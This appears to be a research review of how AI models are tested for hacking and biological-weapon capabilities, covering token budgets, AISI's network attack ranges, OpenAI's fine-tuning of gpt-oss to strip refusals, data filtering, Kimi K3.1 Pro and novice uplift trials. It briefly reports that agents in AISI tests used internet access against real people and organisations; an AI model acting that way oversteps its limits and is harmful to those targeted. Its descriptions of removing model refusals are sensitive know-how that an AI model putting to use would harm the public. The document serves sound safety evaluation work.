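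Other researchers have found that extra tokens eventually stop helping. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studies agents that try to improve another AI model by training it further. Extra tokens brought clear gains when the agents prepared a model for easier benchmarks, though most of the gain came early. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems and the hardest test in the study, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more correct answer, which is within the range of chance. The agents used the tokens to refine their initial strategy and did not find a better one.

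*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs by coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex with the simpler method of making independent attempts and keeping the best. It measures performance in Elo, the rating system used in chess. Ratings from independent attempts rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing used. On four open-ended benchmarks, the agents improved no faster than that line once they had compacted their records a few times. On programming contest problems with the same judge, expert human contestants improved faster than the line as they spent more effort.

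These results are compatible with AISI's, which showed a steady gain on hacking tasks with each doubling of the token budget. But they limit how well a bigger token budget can substitute for human expertise. If skilled people get more out of extra effort than agents do, a team of experts directing a model may achieve results that the model could not achieve without them on any affordable number of tokens.

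### Attacks on a simulated network

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that AISI built to test attacks longer than a single hacking task. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between computers, to take data from a protected database. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on this network and on a seven-step attack against an industrial control system.

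With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and Folkerts and colleagues saw no plateau. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. The operator needed no particular technical skill to benefit from the larger budget, whereas Palisade's staff spent five weeks improving their agent for InterCode, which someone with money but no expertise could not have done.

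Soon afterwards, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts at 100 million tokens, which no model had done before. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete the industrial attack, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

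No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million, generous by the standards of a year earlier, would have reported that no model could complete it. That conclusion would not have held for anyone willing to use three times as many tokens.

AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes one with stronger security controls and no planted weaknesses. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

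These conditions favoured the models in some ways. Nobody was defending either network, setting off alarms on The Last Ones did not count against a model, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks.

AISI used to give agents internet access in some tests, to match the tools an attacker would have. In August 2026 it reported that agents had used this access against real people and organisations, and it paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls on internet access that followed. These controls were necessary, but they probably make the tests less representative of what an attacker can do.

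### Time horizons under a cap

AISI also summarizes its results on separate hacking tasks as a time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that, with the same budget, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

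In July, AISI recalculated the horizons at 50 million tokens. The estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours, and the estimate for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Older models gained less, so the trend across models released in the past year became about 60% steeper. That increase would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

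AISI already knew that the 2.5 million-token cap understated what models could do. It kept the cap so that results would stay comparable over time, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate horizons. The 14-hour estimate should therefore be treated with caution. It is also longer than any task AISI tested, since the longest takes a person 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on just a few of them.

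Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people can shift time horizons substantially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the software tasks of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and popularised the time horizon as a measure. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed doubling times by less than 10%. AISI's horizons depend on similar human estimates. Because AISI used the same estimates at both budgets, the sevenfold difference between the two horizons is probably more reliable than the figure of 14 hours.

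METR's more recent *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that depended on judgment than on coding. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. The weaker results on judgment fit AISI's view that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work.

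### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI explains the effect of the cap by comparing the tokens that a task needs with the time it would take a skilled person. For 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it found the cheapest successful attempt by any model. The results follow a power law:

tokens ≈ c · h^β

where h is the human time in hours, c is a constant and β is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If β is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If β is 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

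A cap of C tokens therefore rules out every task longer than

h = (C/c)^(1/β)

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, and no model completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens, which gives a rough rate of 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, with β = 1, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would rule out tasks longer than about 1 hour 40 minutes, and a cap of 50 million would rule out those longer than 33 hours. A model with a small budget can fully attempt short tasks but runs out of tokens partway through long ones, which evaluators record as failures. Horizons depend heavily on long tasks, so these failures affect them most.

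The law is a rough guide, and AISI warns of wide variation around it. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, although at the rate for The Last Ones, an eight-hour task would take 12 million. AISI's rule of thumb is that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. That is a steeper increase than under its fitted law, by which a 40-hour week of work needs at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour. The law also implies that a budget 20 times as large should allow tasks at least 20 times as long, but the measured horizons grew by a factor of six or seven, probably because models also fail for reasons other than a lack of tokens.

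### What the two ends of the curve say about attackers

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of results across computing budgets, because results at large budgets show what well-resourced actors could achieve and results at small budgets show what people with little money could.

In AISI's March tests, attempts with a 50 million token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 at the average price. Many individuals could afford one attempt, and almost any organised group could afford the full set. The Zero Energy result suggests that $50 can now pay for an attack on a better protected network, if the attacker has a strong enough model without safeguards, which few people do. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven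 months earlier, so people who modify open-weight models would have to wait for a comparable one.

Money matters more when attackers have to choose between many cheap attempts and a few expensive ones. Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets, which produce almost no successes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as extra tokens go into attempts that would fail anyway.

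If every attempt runs to its limit, the invented model in the table uses the fewest tokens per success when the limit is about 3 million tokens per attempt. It then succeeds 8% of the time and uses about 37 million tokens per success. With a limit of 50 million tokens, it succeeds 30% of the time but uses about 167 million tokens per success, 4.5 times as many. A criminal with thousands of interchangeable targets would choose the smaller limit and move on after a failure, while a state that wants access to one particular network would choose the larger limit, or one several times higher.

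AISI suggested that evaluators could use the lowest point of this cost curve to choose a budget without overspending. That budget would suit an evaluator worried about the criminal, but it would be far too small for one worried about the state.

### Minimum informative budgets

Testing every model at every budget is expensive, so AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test. It would raise the budget until the hardest task that a model can solve stops getting harder. A low score at that point would reflect the model's ability, while a low score at a smaller budget might only mean that the budget was too small.

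This rule is better than a fixed cap because it adjusts to each model. It still stops testing when a curve flattens, though, so it shares the invented evaluators' weaknesses. The flattening applies to one scaffold and one way of spending tokens, and HealthBench shows how different the result can be when the same tokens go into separate attempts. The test also needs tasks that the model cannot yet do. Mythos Preview had solved all of AISI's longest tasks, so the difficulty of the hardest task it could solve would have leveled off at a small budget because AISI had run out of tasks.

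The tested budgets may also be too small for the longest tasks. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has models rebuild existing programs. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A billion tokens is ten times AISI's largest budget for The Last Ones.

AISI hopes to predict results at large budgets from smaller runs, which would mean extending the logarithmic rule beyond the budgets that anyone has tested. In the meantime, it has released a tool that reduces the number of repeated attempts. In *Optimal stopping*, the tool ended testing once the estimated score was precise or had stopped changing, which cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because evaluators may be looking for a single rare success.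 AISI tried it on public benchmarks of mathematics, science questions and writing. The tool can show that a model's score at 10 million tokens is precise, but evaluators would still have to run the model at 100 million tokens to learn its score at that budget.

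## OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss before releasing its weights

If testers discover that a larger token budget makes a closed model dangerous, its developer can tighten the filters on the model's inputs and outputs, close suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. None of this works once the developer has published the weights, because other people then run their own copies. The developer therefore has to judge before release how much effort anyone will ever put into the model.

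Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists five properties of models with downloadable weights: more people can use them, users can customise them more freely, users can adapt and run them on their own computers, the developer cannot rescind access, and the developer cannot monitor or moderate how they are used.

### Who retrains an open model

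People retrain open models for many reasons, most of them harmless, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents. Others train models to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites several "uncensored" versions of earlier models that anyone can download. It also points out that harmless training in general science or security can give a model harmful abilities.

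Many hobbyists together can put in more work than a small team of evaluators. Twenty evaluators working on a model for two months would put in about 170 weeks, while a thousand hobbyists who each spent one week a year on it would put in 3,000 weeks over three years. The hobbyists' total overstates their progress, because many of them will try the same obvious things. But they often publish their retrained models, so each can start from the best result so far, and people who couldn't retrain a model themselves can download one. The developer learns of this work only if somebody publishes it.

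The number of copies of an open-weight model can be very large. According to NIST, the US standards agency, OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than 20 times as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in its first month as Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, had in its own.

### The adversary OpenAI imitated

Developers of earlier open models had mostly estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, the team retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

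Zhang found that developers often leave their assumptions about threat actors unstated. Wallace and colleagues described theirs fairly precisely:

- **Skill:** the adversary understands machine learning and has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.
- **Computing:** the adversary can spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on processor time.
- **Data:** the adversary can collect specialist material on the harmful subject.
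- **Limits:** the adversary cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on one that exists.

To act as an adversary, OpenAI's researchers used the company's most effective internal methods, which it also uses to train its own reasoning models. They removed almost all of the model's refusals without lowering its scores on general tests. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking, with access to a command line and a browser.

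OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk policy at which a model could, for instance, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, it was probably below "High" too.

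### Biology results

Four tests measured abilities that someone making a biological weapon would need. Three of them have a published expert score for comparison.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
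| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in procedures not found online | – | Worse | Significantly better |

On the Gryphon test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it exceeded the expert score. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed this ability. On debugging laboratory procedures, the retrained model still scored below the experts, even after extra training aimed at that weakness.

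SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues also had many copies of the model vote on each answer, but this did not improve its results on the two tests where they tried it.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Many people already remove refusals from open models, and a browser is an ordinary tool. An adversary with far less than a seven-figure budget could therefore probably get much of the gain, though perhaps not all of it, because OpenAI trained the model specifically to use the browser well.

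### Hacking results

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 CTF challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested the model on five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps.

Retraining raised the score on professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3. On the simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. These scores don't show which model is more capable, but they are evidence that none of them could do the task without hints.

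The original model had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser also helped little, as the retrained model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found useful information with it in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints or abandoned approaches that were working, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge.

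Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the score, including training on a stronger model's successful runs and letting the model pick the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated how far repeated attempts could go, by fitting a curve to the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts:

success after k attempts (%) = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

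Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α reflects how alike the attempts are. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts count as only ten independent ones, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason. On OpenAI's fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, for example searching open-source code for flaws. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system, where each failure risks discovery.

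### OpenAI's decision and what it depends on

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already freely available, but would not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The researchers thank METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, for feedback, but do not report what these reviewers objected to. They do list weaknesses they identified themselves, several of which concern the adversary.

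The conclusion depends on OpenAI's effort being at least as good as any real adversary's. That is plausible for the training method, where OpenAI in 2025 was ahead of nearly everyone, but less plausible for data. OpenAI's hacking data had many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and a state hacking unit may have a large collection of those. OpenAI also used simple scaffolds, though it cites earlier work in which more elaborate ones improved results. On InterCode CTF, a better scaffold and extra attempts had raised the number of tasks GPT-4o solved from 26 to 79. OpenAI therefore probably exceeded a state's effort in training method but fell short in data and scaffolds, and it gives no reason to think that better training makes up for the difference.

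OpenAI also did not test whether an adversary could restore knowledge by training the model on large amounts of new text. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of the original training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. To see whether the halving mattered, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction, and found similar biology scores. It took this as a sign that adding biology text back might bring no quick gains. But the comparison tests only the effect of the halving, and OpenAI acknowledges that restoring the filtered documents might raise the score further.

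Another assumption is that an adversary's methods will stay as they were in August 2025. People will be able to retrain gpt-oss for many years, with better techniques and help from stronger models. This matters especially for the hacking result, because the model failed mostly from poor general skills as an agent, and better general training might fix those failures without teaching it anything about hacking.

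Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added in biology, which makes their conclusion more cautious. But the comparison also depends on the order of releases. If every new open model scored three points above the best existing one, each release would look marginal, yet after ten releases the best open model would have gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend weighing the absolute level of risk as well.

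In hacking they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so their evidence about other open models comes from biology. NIST's later tests fill part of the gap:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | Cybench (CTF tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
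| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |

DeepSeek R1-0528 was one of the open models OpenAI used for comparison in biology. In hacking, gpt-oss beat it by 6 points on one test and 14 on the other, a larger lead than the biology results would suggest. gpt-oss also scored slightly above Claude Opus 4 on Cybench. NIST's table gives one score per model, so it does not show how much retraining would add.

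### Retraining a model that never learned the material

OpenAI measured how much an adversary could gain with a given amount of effort, whereas *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examined how much effort an adversary would need to teach a model knowledge it had never acquired. The researchers were from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford.

They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same amount of text. For some, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

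They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for it without being harmful themselves. A model can score 46% on the standard version by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they kept only questions that other models could not guess from the answers alone, and ran a separate test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

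They then attacked their own models by retraining them on the kind of biology text they had filtered out. Their largest attack ran for 10,000 steps (updates of the model's parameters) and used about 305 million tokens. The filtered models' scores stayed low throughout. In earlier studies, safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text undid one such safeguard but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

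This evidence of resistance extends only to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $150 at the price Wei and colleagues paid for a slightly older processor. That is thousands of times less than the computing budget of OpenAI's imagined adversary. The scores had not risen by the end of the test, but as with the evaluators' flattening curve, the results cannot rule out a later rise, such as after 100,000 steps.

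O'Brien and colleagues argue that data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably require even scarcer expertise. These requirements would stop most hobbyists but would be a much smaller obstacle for a state with its own biologists, although such a state might also have less need of the model.

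An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge while using the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of their defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages. Testing the two attacks only separately would have made the defences look stronger than they were.

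O'Brien and colleagues' models are also small and far weaker than gpt-oss, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. They suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents, and they found it much less effective against general tendencies such as producing toxic text. By the same reasoning, filtering should work less well for a skill that a model can learn from ordinary material.

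### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking seems to be such a skill. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of the company's earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with far more computing spent on the later stages of training.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily during this extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

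It then tested models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
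| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so most of the new hacking ability came from something else, presumably better general coding. Extra attempts might recover the lost points. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, five attempts instead of three would be enough for the released model to pass 90.5%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so it would probably need more, but an attacker working on a private copy of a program can try many times.

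Moonshot compared two models it had trained itself, which measures the effect of leaving the material out, not the effort needed to put it back. O'Brien and colleagues measured that effort for facts about biology. Nothing in their results suggests that a strong coding model would take as long to learn security.

The table also bears on OpenAI's assumption that retraining gpt-oss would not bring dramatic gains, because the model had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained it narrowly on hacking puzzles, and it improved very little. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, much more broadly, across hundreds of subjects, and its score nearly tripled. The two companies used different tests, and few groups could match Moonshot's effort. Even so, Kimi K3 had a lot of room to improve for any group that could, and a developer who had retrained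 it only on hacking exercises might well have missed most of that improvement.

Like OpenAI, Moonshot justifies its release by comparing the model with others. It aims not to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability with open weights, and it reports that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it also argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their software, including old systems that few people examine. The defensive benefit is real, but the comparison with closed models leaves out the safeguards and monitoring around them. Anyone who has the weights can retrain K3.1 Pro and use it without the company noticing.

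AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the earlier Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, averaged step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had directed it and given it initial access. According to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests, so the agencies did not have to retrain the model to get this result.

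AISI estimates that open models lag closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The Decoder quotes AISI's warning that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

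## Novices using AI models for biology tasks

OpenAI's researchers knew how to retrain gpt-oss and had plenty of computing power. Most people who use AI models have neither advantage and may get less out of a model than its evaluators do. Researchers test this by comparing people who have a model with similar people who do not, and call the difference in performance "uplift".

Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much AI models help novices with biology tasks. In one, the models more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and coding problems, but in the other they made no clear difference to how many novices completed a series of laboratory tasks.

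### Written and coding problems

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), a team from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered short questions over two months, using AI models for some but not others. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one longer coding task, and the researchers randomly assigned who could use AI.

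Participants had up to 90 minutes for most of the short questions and up to 13 hours for the longest problem. Those with AI could use several of the strongest models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and could compare the models' answers. Participants without AI could search the web.

AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, making it about three and a half times as high. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

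On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts also answered. But novices had up to 90 minutes per question and experts only 15 to 30, so the comparison does not show how the two groups would perform with equal time.

### Models that did better alone

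The models often scored higher when nobody was helping them:

| Set of questions | Novices with AI | AI models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best | – |

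On molecular biology methods, the models alone scored almost twice as high as the novices using them. The researchers made little effort to elicit this performance, giving each model the question once with no worked examples.

Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest exception, but it is weak evidence that novices add something. It had only 18 questions, and novices could spend up to four hours on each and use a research tool that searches the web. A few found the questions posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for that test early.

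Novices probably did worse than the models partly because they trusted them too little. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half were unsure what to do when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Participants could also stop if they judged they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly report. Scores in the AI group rose over time on most of the tests, so some participants may have stopped too early, as evaluators may do when they stop testing because scores seem to be leveling off.

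An evaluator who reported only the models' own scores would therefore have overestimated what these novices could do with the models. But that gap offers little protection, because a novice could close most of it by copying the model's answer. Nobody knows in advance which model will do best, but on the pathogen questions even the average model matched the novices.

Safeguards did not seem to hinder many participants either. The abstract reports that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information. The underlying measure is weaker than that claim, since it counts people whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty.

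AI did not help on one set, a long virology design problem, where novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed the hardest part, finding the right information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the scores on this problem are less reliable than the others.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

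*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About half were studying a biological science. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions.

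The five tasks represented stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without their usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

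The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
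| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a three-quarters reduction to more than a doubling.

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of finishing.

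The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average.

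They interpret the results to mean that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase completion but brought a modest benefit. The evidence for the benefit is suggestive at best. The trial is more useful for ruling out very large effects, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate on a typical task.

### Why the results differ

A written question usually contains everything a model needs to answer it, and a novice can paste it in. In the laboratory, the model has only the information that the novice notices and reports. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly a visual skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

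Feedback in laboratory work is also slow. A participant might learn only days later that a step had failed, and then have to work out which of many earlier choices had caused it. The main measure required success at three tasks in eight weeks, so a participant could fail because of one persistent mistake. Someone answering a multiple-choice question, by contrast, can get it right without understanding why.

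Novices in the laboratory also used the models sparingly. The heaviest user's conversations came to about 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, while AISI allowed 50 million for a single attempt at a hacking task. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is very large. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so using more tokens may not have helped without better questions.

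*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that novices failed because they lacked manual skill. It draws on a review of the participants' conversations and notebooks by SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation. The review looked at the DNA task, which begins with a planning step that needs only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who had requested materials seemed to have passed this step, but only 12 of them then succeeded in the laboratory.

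But many participants had requested several options, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. Of the other 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 succeeded, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. The models had often given incorrect advice.

If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group. The rate in the internet group was 18.4%. The AI group's figure would probably be lower than 32%, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work. Still, better advice could have made AI substantially helpful on this task, where it had no measurable benefit, without any improvement in the novices' manual skill.

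### Expert teams

Neither study tested experts with AI. Experts might gain more from a model than novices, because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their result differs from reports that AI speeds up trained researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, adds that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring fields where they lack knowledge.

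Experts have less to gain on tasks they can already do, and they do not always use a model well. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of medical consultations, doctors with AI did only modestly better than doctors without it, and worse than leading models alone. The doctors using AI exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the model and left many of its good recommendations out of their answers. Had they included every recommendation it made, they would have outscored the model. A study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

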